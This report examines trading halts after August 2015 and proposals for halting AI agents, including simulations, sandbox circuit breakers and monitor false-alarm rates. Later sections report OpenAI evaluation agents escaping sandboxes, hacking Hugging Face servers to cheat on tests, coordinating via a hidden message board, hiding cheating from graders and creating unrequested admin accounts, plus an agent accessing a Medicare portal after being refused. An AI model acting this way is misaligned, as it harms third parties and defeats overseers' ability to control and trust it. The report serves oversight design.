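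It may have been lucky that the halt didn't happen. SPY recovered so quickly that a 15-minute halt starting at, say, 9:33 would have lasted well past the recovery. But buyers and sellers in the rest of the market might have used the time to bring prices back in line with one another. Some market makers had stayed away because they feared a halt, so the market suffered some of the harm of a halt without getting any of the benefit.

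The missing prices can't explain everything. QQQ, a large fund that holds only Nasdaq-listed shares, traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37, even though all those shares had opened on time. The NYSE called its own late openings "at most, a secondary factor". It had an obvious interest in playing them down, but the QQQ example gives its claim some support.

### Which funds paused

About four-fifths of exchange-traded products did not pause on August 24, 2015. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy (2016) of the SEC looked for what distinguished those that did. They studied 926 ETFs, 231 of which had paused at least once. They excluded leveraged funds, because these have wider price bands, and funds that trade too rarely to measure.

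Funds were more likely to pause when they faced heavy selling or a shortage of buyers. Gerig and Murphy divided the funds into quarters by how much their volume jumped, and those in the top quarter were seven times as likely to pause as those in the bottom quarter. When they divided the funds by the drop in order-book depth, the ratio was five. By far the strongest predictor was how closely a fund usually followed the S&P 500. The funds that followed it most closely were 21 times as likely to pause as those that followed it least.

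About half of the larger funds that held US shares paused, compared with 7 per cent of those that held foreign shares and 4 per cent of those that held bonds or commodities. Investors rushing to get out of US shares would naturally have sold the funds that held them, but the market makers for those funds also depended most on the prices that were missing. Even after Gerig and Murphy allowed for volume and depth, funds that followed the S&P 500 were still more likely to pause, so something else was probably involved, possibly the missing prices.

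Funds that hold foreign shares trade in New York every day while the shares' home markets are closed, and this rarely causes trouble. Market makers in those funds expect to work without current prices and have other ways to estimate what the shares are worth. On 24 August, market makers in funds of US shares lost prices they usually had, which may have been worse than never having them.

SPY and IVV are both S&P 500 funds and hold the same shares, but only IVV paused that morning. The late openings affected both equally, so they can't explain the difference. IVV had lost more of its order-book depth, and a much smaller fraction of its shares usually changes hands each day. Gerig and Murphy used these measures to rank the 20 funds that followed the index most closely, and the seven that had paused took the top seven places. But they had fitted the ranking formula to data that included the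 same funds, which makes this result less impressive. Across the whole sample, the formula explained only about a fifth of the variation.

### One pause after another

Wilson and colleagues count 79 securities that paused at least five times. Together these accounted for 552 pauses, 43 per cent of the day's total. Some pauses came less than a minute after trading had opened or reopened, according to the ICI, a trade association for investment funds.

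A pause does little good if it ends while there are still far more sellers than buyers. NYSE Arca used collars to limit how far the price could move in an auction, but they were too narrow for the imbalances that morning. Sell orders that an auction couldn't fill went straight into ordinary trading, along with orders waiting on other exchanges, and could push the price down to its new limit and start another pause. One market participant told the NYSE, "What we need is not a time-based halt but a liquidity-based halt".

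More than 60 per cent of the pauses happened because prices were rising, so they obstructed the buyers they were supposed to attract. One market maker described the pattern to the NYSE as "elevator down" and "stairs up". The bands still doubled at the open and narrowed at 9:45, so a recovery could trigger more pauses than the fall had. A fund that had opened at $100 with a 10 per cent band could fall to $90, pause, fall to $81 and pause again. If buyers came back after 9:45, the band was only 5 per cent wide, and a rapid recovery could hit limits at about $85, $89, $94 and $98, with a pause of five minutes or more at each.

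Other pauses had little to do with the crash. If a security had no opening trade, LULD used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell as the first reference price. Suppose a rarely traded fund closed at $20, and the first offers of the day were to buy at $19 and sell at $41. The midpoint would be $30, so a band of 20 per cent would run from $24 to $36, and nobody could trade the fund at $20. The exchanges had been working on this problem before 24 August. Using data that Justia (2016) reproduces, they linked most pauses to securities that had opened on a midpoint.

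Trading also sometimes resumed without any limits, because exchanges didn't have to wait for the new price bands before restarting. The gap usually lasted only a few thousandths of a second, but Wilson and colleagues count 4,059 trades outside the bands in those gaps, across 453 securities.

### How the exchanges changed the rules

The exchanges first changed how the reference price was set. Under an amendment that the SEC approved in April 2016, a security with no opening trade generally starts the day with its previous closing price as the reference price, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves "Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan Amendment to Prevent Trading Pauses*. The NYSE expected this to remove 80 to 90 per cent of the spurious pauses.

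Under a later amendment, other venues have to wait both for the listing exchange to reopen a paused share and for new price bands. The exchanges believed the amendment would reduce repeat pauses in the same share, according to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017).

The exchanges also agreed on a common auction procedure, which Nasdaq set out in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2016). Suppose a share has paused at a lower band of $95, and its orders balance only at $82. Each collar step is 5 per cent of $95, or $4.75.

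| Time since the auction period began | Lowest price allowed | Result if orders balance at $82 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $90.25 | Extend the pause |
| 10 minutes | $85.50 | Extend the pause |
| 15 minutes | $80.75 | Reopen at $82 |

Under the old rules, the same share could have reopened too high, fallen and paused again, whereas now it has one longer pause. The upper collar stays at the old upper band throughout, so the share can recover in a single step if buyers return quickly. Nasdaq also proposed barring traders from asking it to cancel trades from these auctions as errors, which would remove one of the risks that had kept market makers away.

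The wider opening bands stayed in place longer. The asset manager BlackRock asked for the same band all day in *US Equity Market Structure* (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015), but the SEC didn't agree to end the doubling at the open until 2019. The NYSE gave designated market makers more freedom to open trading in shares electronically on volatile days and stopped accepting stop-loss orders.

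Pausing a share for longer, until its orders balance, makes the funds that hold it harder to price, because their market makers have one price fewer to work with in the meantime. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that this could make wrong fund prices more common and longer-lasting, but they expect traders to be more willing to buy if they trust the reopening price. That seems reasonable when a few shares pause but less convincing when hundreds do, and LULD still pauses each share separately. The NYSE suggested considering a market-wide halt triggered by the number of paused securities, which would respond to this kind of disorder much better than one triggered by an index. The present market-wide rule still depends only on the S&P 500.

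### Whether the changes worked

The average day had 43 pauses in 2025, about the same as the 39 in 2015, before the changes. The later repairs were meant for bad days, and the SEC had expected more pauses when it narrowed the opening bands, so the similar average isn't a sign of failure. April 2025 was a severe test, when the S&P 500 lost about a tenth of its value in two days after new US tariffs. The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* nevertheless concludes that the daytime bands need no adjustment. This is mildly encouraging, but the report comes from the plan's own operators, and its conclusion covers the width of the bands, not whether shares pause repeatedly.

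March 2020 is a poor test of the repairs, because on three of the four days the market-wide halt stopped all trading within minutes of the opening. The single-share rules didn't have to operate through an hour of panic, as they had in 2015, and funds didn't keep trading while the rest of the market was shut. If anything, those days suggest that stopping everything together avoids some of the problems of partial halts.

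One of the old problems recurred in January 2023, when some early trades on the NYSE took place without price bands. The ban on such trading didn't prevent them because it applies to restarts after a pause, not to the start of the day.

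## Proposals to apply market-style halts to AI agents

US exchanges designed their halts for trading programs that follow fixed instructions, and have had more than a decade to fix them. AI agents can read the news, reason about it and choose their own trades. Central bankers have started to ask whether markets need new halts for these agents, and some AI researchers also want automatic halts for agents that do other kinds of work.

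### The Bank of England's question

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised the idea at a conference of central bankers on 30 June 2026 (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly, and that many agents reacting in the same way to the same event could make a bad day in the market worse. She asked whether markets would need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

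Breeden also doubted that firms could keep a human in the loop to check every action an agent takes. If nobody approves each trade, people need another fallback for when they can no longer trust the agents to continue.

Breeden listed halts as one of several remedies that researchers could test, along with making markets more resilient and building public policy aims into the agents' objectives. Her suggestion was more tentative than the Computer Weekly headline *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, which makes it sound like a plan.

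Exchanges already halt trading after a large enough price move, whatever caused it, so a halt for AI would have to do something these halts don't. It could use a different trigger, such as hundreds of agents placing the same order within a minute. It could also stop only the agents and let everyone else trade, but exchanges would then need to know which orders came from agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that financial firms still have to work out how to establish which system started a transaction, whom it was acting for and what it had permission to do.

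The Bank is studying how AI agents behave in Project Logos, a simulated financial market where agents built on large language models manage portfolios. Its partners are Germany's central bank and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks. The three institutions want to learn which parts of an agent's design cause herding, when many agents make the same trade at once. Breeden said the work could also test remedies. A simulation would let researchers run the same crash with and without a halt, which they could not do with the real halts of March 2020.

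### Risks without a faulty agent

Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole UK financial system. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports Hall's warning that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of liquidity. Exchanges designed halts for price swings and missing liquidity, but halts would do little about collusion, because agents that kept prices slightly worse for everyone else might never cause a sharp move.

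The Committee's own assessment followed in November 2026. According to Business Quarter, the Committee warned that agents could make deposits and investments move faster, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent did what its owner intended. This is a good argument for a common rule, because a firm has reason to use a kill switch only when its own agent has gone wrong.

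The Committee thought that firms still made only limited use of agents in the most critical financial functions, and it wanted safeguards to develop as agents gained more authority. A survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October supports this view. Among the firms that answered the full survey, 80 per cent used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46 per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22 per cent had agents with "conditional autonomy". Only 2 per cent had given agents broad autonomy, so for now a halt designed for agents would mostly be a precaution.

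International work has focused on individual firms. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from many countries, opened a consultation in June 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI. Business Quarter counts twelve practices, in areas including management oversight, testing and incident handling. Such practices could help a firm stop its own faulty agent, much as the market access rule should have helped Knight Capital. They would be less useful when many agents that work properly all sell at once.

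### Doubts from the AI Consortium

The Bank of England and the FCA also run the AI Consortium, whose members come from banks, technology companies and universities. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (February 2026) record two doubts about stopping agents. The views are the members' own and don't indicate future policy.

One doubt was that agents might decide too quickly for existing kill switches and circuit breakers to keep up. This is a serious problem for any stop that requires somebody to notice a fault, call a manager and get permission. It is less serious for a fully automatic rule like CME's Stop Logic, though the rule's effectiveness still depends on its trigger.

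The other doubt was that a kill switch might block payments across the financial system when it shut down a troublesome system. This objection is harder to answer. When share trading stops for 15 minutes, most investors trade later. But a company that doesn't receive a payment may be unable to make its own, so the harm can spread during the halt. The proposal to freeze cryptocurrency tokens during a crash had a similar flaw.

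Some members asked whether AI agents posed any risk that ordinary algorithmic trading did not. Others answered that an agent can respond differently to the same input at different times, and that agents might operate on a much larger scale. The inconsistency matters for halts because a firm can't be sure that an agent that behaved well near a threshold in testing will do so again.

Another group in the Consortium, which was working on "edge cases" (new and high-impact uses of AI), thought that firms might need preset circuit breakers for some of the riskier systems. By the next meeting it had a four-step method, according to the June edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). A firm would identify the type of failure, detect it from observable signals, gather the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls chosen beforehand.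 The method has no step for restarting the system, whereas much of the work on US trading halts since 2015 has focused on how trading restarts.

At the same meeting, members distinguished between trouble that spreads within minutes, such as an outage at a company that supplies AI to many firms, and errors that build up slowly in many firms at once. The slow errors might show up only when someone compared the firms. An automatic halt would help mainly with the fast kind of trouble. The members concluded that supervisors should also ask whether the wider system can observe, test and contain agents. Breeden, who co-chairs the Consortium, asked almost the same question in her Sintra speech.

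### A stop that doesn't wait for the model

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) is the most detailed test of halts for trading agents. It reviewed 15 academic designs for agents that trade using a language model. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without first waiting for the model to finish reasoning. Seven of the designs had published code, and none of it enforced a loss or position limit outside the model.

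TradingAgents, the most popular of these designs, has several AI "analysts" debate before a trade. When Wang and Saxena ran it five times in its fastest configuration, it typically took more than four minutes to reach a decision. They estimate that even someone who trades once a day needs to be able to react to a shock within about ten seconds.

They therefore recommend separating a slow "thinking path", where the model reasons, from a "fast path" of simple rules that can freeze new orders and cancel most waiting ones without input from the model. During a shock, the agent shouldn't begin a new round of reasoning. This also protects against an attacker who has fooled the model with false information, because the model can't override the freeze.

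To see what harm the lack of controls might cause, Wang and Saxena gave three language models 300 shares each and showed them a series of market situations, some of which included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company. One model sold in 77 per cent of these cases and the other two sold every time, nearly always the whole holding. The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in a $100 share, with up to 800 agents that behaved like the models and made a decision every four minutes.

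Wang and Saxena tested three controls. The fast path froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price fell unusually far within a minute. Hard limits capped each agent's holding and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3 per cent of a full position. A source check let the agents act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it. They also tested a version of LULD. The table shows the average deepest price fall with 400 agents based on the DeepSeek model, both after a fake headline and during a crash like that of 2010, started by large outside sales.

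| | Fake headline | Crash started by outside sales |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, LULD only | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| 400 agents, hard limits only | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, fast path only | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, source check only | 0.1% | 17.3% |

The source check made the fake headline harmless but did nothing in the outside crash, where the agents were reacting to the price. LULD reduced the damage in the outside crash, but it never paused trading after the fake headline in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents made their decisions at different points in the four-minute cycle, so their sales arrived slowly enough for LULD's moving band to follow the price down. Members of the AI Consortium had worried about the opposite problem, that agents would be too fast for existing stops.

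The fast path could react sooner because its threshold was much tighter. It froze orders after a fall of three standard deviations, or three times the typical price change in a calm minute. In the simulated market, that works out to less than 25 cents on a $100 share, whereas LULD allows a fall of about $5. An exchange couldn't stop everyone's trading over 25 cents, but a firm can stop its own agents because a mistaken halt inconveniences only the firm and its customers.

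### Halting instead of selling

A limit on losses can either stop the agent from trading, so that the investor keeps the shares, or sell the shares to prevent further losses. Wang and Saxena found that selling was disastrous when many agents did it. With a rule that sold after a 3 per cent loss, 400 of 450 simulated shocks ended with the price falling by more than half. Each round of sales pushed other agents past their limits, just as stop-loss orders can trigger one another. Adding the fast path didn't solve this because the forced sales bypassed it. The outside crash still ended in collapse in all 150 runs.

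Wang and Saxena also tested whether a halt could leave investors stuck with a share that is losing value for good reason. They reduced the share's true value by 8 per cent. Without controls, the agents' selling pushed the price about 10 per cent below the new value, and their investors ended up 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held on. With the fast path and the hard limits, the price settled almost exactly at the new value. The investors still suffered the 8 per cent loss, but they avoided selling near the bottom.

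The fast path also caused false halts, because the agents' own trades sometimes moved the price enough to trigger it. In a calm hour, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 agents based on Google's Gemini model 2.4 times. At ten minutes per halt, the Gemini agents could have been halted for about 24 minutes of a calm hour on average. A looser threshold of five standard deviations reduced the average to 0.2 halts for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini, and still gave good protection when combined with the hard limits.

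These results probably make halting look better than it would be in a real crash. The simulated market contains value traders who always buy when the price is below $100, and buy more the further it falls, so the price recovers by design once the agents stop selling. On 6 May 2010, many firms that would normally have bought had stopped trading. A rule that froze every agent could also remove buyers, since the Gemini agents sometimes bought when the price dipped. The experiment is better evidence that halting agents removes the harm from their own selling than that it would rescue a market with no buyers.

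The crashes also depend on timing. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, only 13 per cent of the fake headlines caused a crash with 400 agents, but 97 per cent did with 600. The basic recommendation doesn't depend on the exact numbers, since a safety rule that has to wait four minutes for a language model will often be too late.

### Stops in hospitals, courts and software

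Wang and Saxena think that people also need to be able to interrupt agents outside finance without depending on the model. In a hospital, the ordering system could refuse a dangerous dose, or a pharmacist could hold the prescription. In a law firm, somebody could check every citation before a document reaches the court. A software company could revoke the credentials that give a coding agent access to its systems.

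Most of these controls block or delay a single action while the agent continues its other work, so they are closer to a price band than to a market halt. Cancelling an agent's credentials is a kill switch. None of these controls stops many agents with different owners at once, which is what a market-wide halt does to traders.

### A circuit breaker for an economy of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes the closest equivalent to a market-wide halt for agents in general. It starts from the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will first appear in a group of agents, none of which has all the necessary skills. One agent might find company documents, another extract the figures, a third analyse them, and a fourth divide up the work and write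 the report.

Testing each agent alone could miss what agents can do as a group. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to interact inside a sandbox, a controlled environment separated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Anything that enters or leaves would pass through monitored channels. The idea builds on another 2025 paper, *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and a different group of co-authors. They argued that agents were on course to form a large economy closely connected to the human one, and discussed ways to design it so that people could still steer it.

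The sandbox would have its own circuit breakers. Software would watch for sudden changes in several measures:

- how often agents make transactions with one another;
- how much of the available resources one group of agents is taking;
- how quickly agents are creating new tools;
- volatility and other signs of risk to the whole system.

The response would depend on how serious the problem was. At first the system might raise the cost of each transaction, or limit how many requests the fastest agents could send. In the most serious cases it would pause all non-essential agent activity.

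In a made-up example, agents in one part of the sandbox normally agree about 1,000 deals a minute for data and computing time, and one morning the number jumps to 20,000. The system charges more for each deal and slows down the busiest agents. If the surge continues and spreads to other parts of the sandbox, the system pauses everything except work already marked as essential. A surge in activity would therefore slow the agents down, unlike in 2010, when a surge in trading volume made the fund manager's algorithm sell faster.

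A surge in agent activity might have a harmless cause, such as a popular new service, so operators would need to know what normal activity looks like. Tomašev and colleagues say what to measure but don't set thresholds. Stock exchanges had decades of price records when they set their thresholds, and they still had to revise them several times.

A US stock-trading pause has a set minimum length and ends with an auction. In the sandbox, the system would automatically refer the problem for analysis, and full activity would resume only after somebody had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. This could avoid repeated pauses like those of August 2015. But the pause would have no time limit, so a problem that nobody understood could keep many useful agents idle and put pressure on the operators to restart them anyway.

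Exempting essential activity is a sensible answer to the Consortium's worry about payments. But someone has to decide beforehand which agents are essential, and those agents would keep running even if they were part of the problem.

### Stopping tasks that agents have handed on

An agent can delegate parts of its work to other agents, which may continue after the first agent has stopped. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the sandbox to track every task an agent starts or delegates. Each agent would have a permanent digital identity linked to a legal owner. Authorised people could stop a single action or the whole agent, and some automatic systems might need the same power because people would be too slow. If an investigation found the stop unnecessary, there would be a procedure for resuming the work safely.

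They would also hide the details of the monitoring from the agents, so the agents couldn't learn to avoid it. Stock markets, by contrast, publish their thresholds. Secrecy might weaken the magnet effect, since an agent that can't see a halt coming has less reason to rush. But it would also make halts harder for the agents' owners to prepare for.

The proposal adds further controls for faster and more dangerous changes. If one agent began creating new agents very quickly, or success rates on test problems suddenly jumped, the system could quarantine the agents involved and limit their computing power. In an emergency, it could switch off the tools that agents use to modify themselves.

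People would check important outputs before they affected the outside world. Tomašev and colleagues think this is probably necessary but may not be enough, because a very capable system might manipulate the reviewers or overwhelm them with requests. They don't expect any single defence to be sufficient, so the circuit breakers are one layer among many.

The main attraction of the market approach is that, as with Stop Logic, nobody has to understand why a trader or agent acts as it does. Tomašev and colleagues argue that regulating the transactions between agents may be easier than ensuring a single, opaque system has the right aims. Their design works only for agents that transact inside the sandbox.

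### A tax on haste

Another idea from high-frequency trading is to slow agents down without stopping them. An agent can send a request at almost no cost, so it can flood others with offers or probe a system thousands of times for weaknesses. Tomašev and colleagues warn that this could lead to flash crashes. They suggest a very small charge on each transaction between agents, modelled on the Tobin tax, a proposed tax on financial transactions, though they accept that the charge would have drawbacks.

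A charge would discourage wasteful activity all the time, whereas a circuit breaker acts only in a crisis. But a charge works only if somebody notices the cost and responds, so a tiny fee on each order would hardly have stopped Knight Capital's faulty router. A charge could make some surges less likely, but operators would still need a way to stop an agent that ignores the cost.

### Six conditions for using a pause

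The argument for giving AI agents the same kind of fallback as trading programs starts from the premises that people can't check everything a fast agent does and often can't take over its work quickly enough when it goes wrong. If the agent is paused instead, they only have to find out what happened and decide whether to restart it. A pause works as a fallback if six further conditions hold, and US share trading meets all of them reasonably well.

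| Condition | How US share trading meets it |
|---|---|
| A measurable trigger: software can detect trouble from something it measures | Exchanges publish prices continuously, and the rules give exact thresholds |
| Full reach: the activity can't simply continue elsewhere | Every US exchange and private venue has to stop trading a paused share |
| Compliance: the system stops when told to | Exchanges stop matching orders, so trading programs don't have to cooperate |
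| A stable stopped state: waiting does little harm | Investors still own their shares, and the companies carry on with their business |
| A useful interval: somebody can use the time to improve matters | Traders can check their data and send in new orders |
| A sound restart: activity can resume without bringing back the same problem | An auction sets one price, and the exchange extends the pause if the orders don't balance |

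If developers and operators can meet the same six conditions for general-purpose agents, a pause should usually be a better fallback than asking a person to take over. All six are necessary because failing one can undo the rest. On 6 May 2010, the NYSE had a measurable trigger and people ready to use the extra time, but its slow trading mode did not cover trading on other exchanges.

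## Whether a general-purpose AI could be caught and stopped in time

An AI agent might evade a pause by carrying on somewhere else, as sellers did in 2010 when the NYSE went into slow mode. It might also go unnoticed until too late, or ignore an order to stop. US exchanges avoid these problems mostly because every trade has to pass through a limited number of regulated venues. A general-purpose agent works across email, websites, code and bank accounts, and no single institution controls its access to all of them.

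### What could play the part of a price

A share price makes a good trigger because it is a single public number that moves when things go wrong, whatever the cause.

An agent that writes code, sends messages and spends money can be measured in many ways, but none of these measures is a good trigger for a pause. Spending is easy to measure, but a $500 payment could be a plane ticket its owner asked for or a transfer to a fraudster. The number of emails is no better a guide, because a thousand could be a newsletter and a single one could give away a company's secrets. An agent going badly wrong may also look unusually productive, much as the huge trading volume on 6 May 2010 looked like a sign of a healthy market.

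In other ways agents are easier to watch than traders. Their actions pass through software that can record each one, and many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a second model can check it for signs of trouble. Some tasks also have an obvious threshold for an alarm. If an agent isn't supposed to use the internet, its first outside connection should set one off. So should the first administrator account that nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, removed 22 such accounts that its agents had created. Detecting the first one wouldn't have required working out what the agents were trying to do.

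Fixed rules can catch only actions that somebody has thought to forbid. An assistant with permission to browse the web, write to strangers and pay bills can do serious harm without breaking any rule. To catch that harm, a detector would have to judge whether each action made sense, and it would sometimes be wrong. When real danger is rare, even a small error rate could make most of its alarms false.

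### A thousand false alarms

Suppose that all the agents in use work a million hours a day between them, and one of those hours is truly dangerous. These figures are only illustrative. Suppose also that a detector always recognises the dangerous hour and raises a false alarm in just 0.1 per cent of the others. Each day it produces:

- real alarms: 1
- false alarms: 999,999 × 0.001, or about 1,000

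An alarm therefore has about a one in a thousand chance of being real, even though the detector is right in about 99.9 per cent of hours. To have only one false stop for each real one, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in a million.

The natural reply is that false stops matter little if they do little harm, as is usually the case with a mistaken five-minute pause in trading a share. Most stops for agents could be milder still, like LULD's limit states or the graded responses that Tomašev and colleagues propose.

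In the example, each alarm might first hold the agent's next action for one minute while a second detector checks the alarm. A thousand false alarms would then take up about 17 agent-hours out of a million. If the second detector wrongly confirmed 1 per cent of them, only ten harmless agents a day would face a longer pause and a human review. Considering only the disruption from false alarms, this reply seems right.

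Requiring two detectors to agree before pausing an agent reduces false alarms only if the detectors make different mistakes. A security engineer's agent that tests her own firm's defences might look like an attacker to both, in which case the second check would add little. Each added check also gives a dangerous agent another chance to escape detection. If two detectors each catch 90 per cent of dangerous cases and their misses are independent, requiring both to agree lowers the share caught to 81 per cent.

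Another way to reduce false alarms is to monitor only the work where danger is more likely. If the dangerous hour always fell among 1,000 hours of security testing, the same detector could run only during those hours and would raise about one false alarm for each real one. Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how well either approach might work.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

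In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack software. It ran the tests in sandboxes meant to have no internet access, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet anyway and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly looking for ways to cheat on the tests.

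OpenAI had seen signs of this much earlier. In late May one of its teams noticed an agent using an improvised message board where agents that were supposed to work alone left notes for one another. The team also saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a cybersecurity tool raised an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the alert to agents using the message board to move through the network and decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

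Late on 4 July heavy activity by the agents crashed an internal service, and the next day investigators found that somebody or something had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had regained internet access.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, when the cybersecurity tool flagged unusual activity on its research network. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

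A pause on 19 July came six days too late to protect Hugging Face. OpenAI had two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the first break-in, so the agents weren't too fast for people to stop. The alert was correct, but the people who checked it let the agents continue. A graded response inherently has this weakness, because the first alarm only leads to a second judgement. The leaders who handled the crash in July also didn't see why the message board mattered, although another team had seen it in May.

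OpenAI staff are now supposed to pause the activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The company is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds. Pausing when in doubt is much closer to how a circuit breaker works than the response on 27 June, when doubt led to more testing.

OpenAI also says that its current monitor, which reads models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. Some even wrote explicitly about hiding their cheating from the software that marked the tests. But OpenAI made this claim about an incident it had already studied in detail. A detector that catches one known attack could still raise far too many alarms in ordinary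 use, and future models may write less openly.

Most of what outsiders know about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the observations in May and the decision of 27 June.

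A narrower search would probably have helped. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The agents that were stuck on these tasks and putting enormous effort into them would have been a fairly small group to watch.

### Twelve weeks to report the Medicare access

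The same search would have missed an earlier incident, because the agent wasn't attacking software. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines. When an Australian health agency refused its request for data, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, didn't notice.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent got into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed an inbox that Services Australia uses for reports of security flaws. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during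 a daily check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in or gain access | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI finds out | 19–20 July | 11 August |
| How it finds out | A security alert, then contact with Hugging Face | A review of past runs |
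| The affected organisation knows | By 16 July, when it disclosed the intrusion | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| Known scale | Code run on 41 servers, four private repositories copied | Aggregate health statistics and internal files |

Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) gives the date of 11 August and reports that the government doesn't think the agent obtained personal data. The harm was therefore small, but OpenAI took 53 days to discover the access and another month to report it. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would flag a million of every billion harmless runs, so a review on this scale would need a much better detector or a way to narrow the search.

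It also wasn't obvious that the agent had done something it shouldn't have. Martin (2026) examined archived copies of the website in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* and found that its own code directed visitors to a page that needed no password. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told him it was "still unclear" whether this was a hack in the normal sense. According to OpenAI's email, which became public later, besides reading an open page, the agent viewed internal program files and created a small test file on the server. Even so, experts were still arguing about the case three months after it happened, while software would have had to decide in seconds.

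Detection seems to have improved. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that an alarm now goes off if a model under test uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had allowed the company to tell the state government of New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours. That is much faster than twelve weeks, but it is only the time OpenAI took to tell the state, and an agent could do a lot before anyone stopped it.

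CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that the Australian government will require AI companies to disclose immediately when their models go rogue. Infobae reports that the official statement doesn't define what counts as a model out of control. Like a circuit breaker, a disclosure law needs a trigger, and lawmakers will find it as hard to specify as engineers do.

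### Reaching every copy

There are few exchanges, and each needs the SEC's permission to operate legally in the United States, so one rule can bind them all. The nearest equivalent in AI is a hosted model, which runs only on computers that its provider owns or rents. If the provider stops answering requests, every agent that depends on the model immediately loses the ability to choose new actions, whoever owns the agent. In principle, one company can therefore stop its own model everywhere without its competitors' cooperation.

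OpenAI's clean-up shows how that can work out in practice. On 20 July it blocked the evaluation from running anywhere in the company. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of models mainly responsible. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July staff found and shut down one more, little-used version from the same family. This took nine days, even though OpenAI controlled the computers and had every reason to hurry. The company is now building a tool to find and halt evaluations by the type of agent, task or work involved, whereas US exchanges already had circuit breakers in place before the crash of March 2020.

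Stopping a model also leaves in place whatever it has already set up. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left on the company's network and used it to regain administrator access. Programs that an agent has started on other people's computers may keep running after the agent is stopped, and its provider may have no right to switch them off.

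Models with open weights are a harder problem. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and a developer who publishes them lets anyone with suitable computers run a copy. Nobody has a list of these copies or a way to stop them all. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities of those that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has a commercial interest in comparisons with open models, but other developers' systems have generally caught up with the leaders before.

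How much this matters depends on the reason for the pause. If one provider's model develops a fault, other models can keep working without harm, just as other exchanges kept trading NYSE-listed shares without harm when the NYSE broke down in July 2015. A pause for hosted models could work well in that case. If thousands of different agents are reacting badly to the same event, a pause that reaches only some of them may do much less good. And a criminal can choose to run an agent on a model that nobody else can stop.

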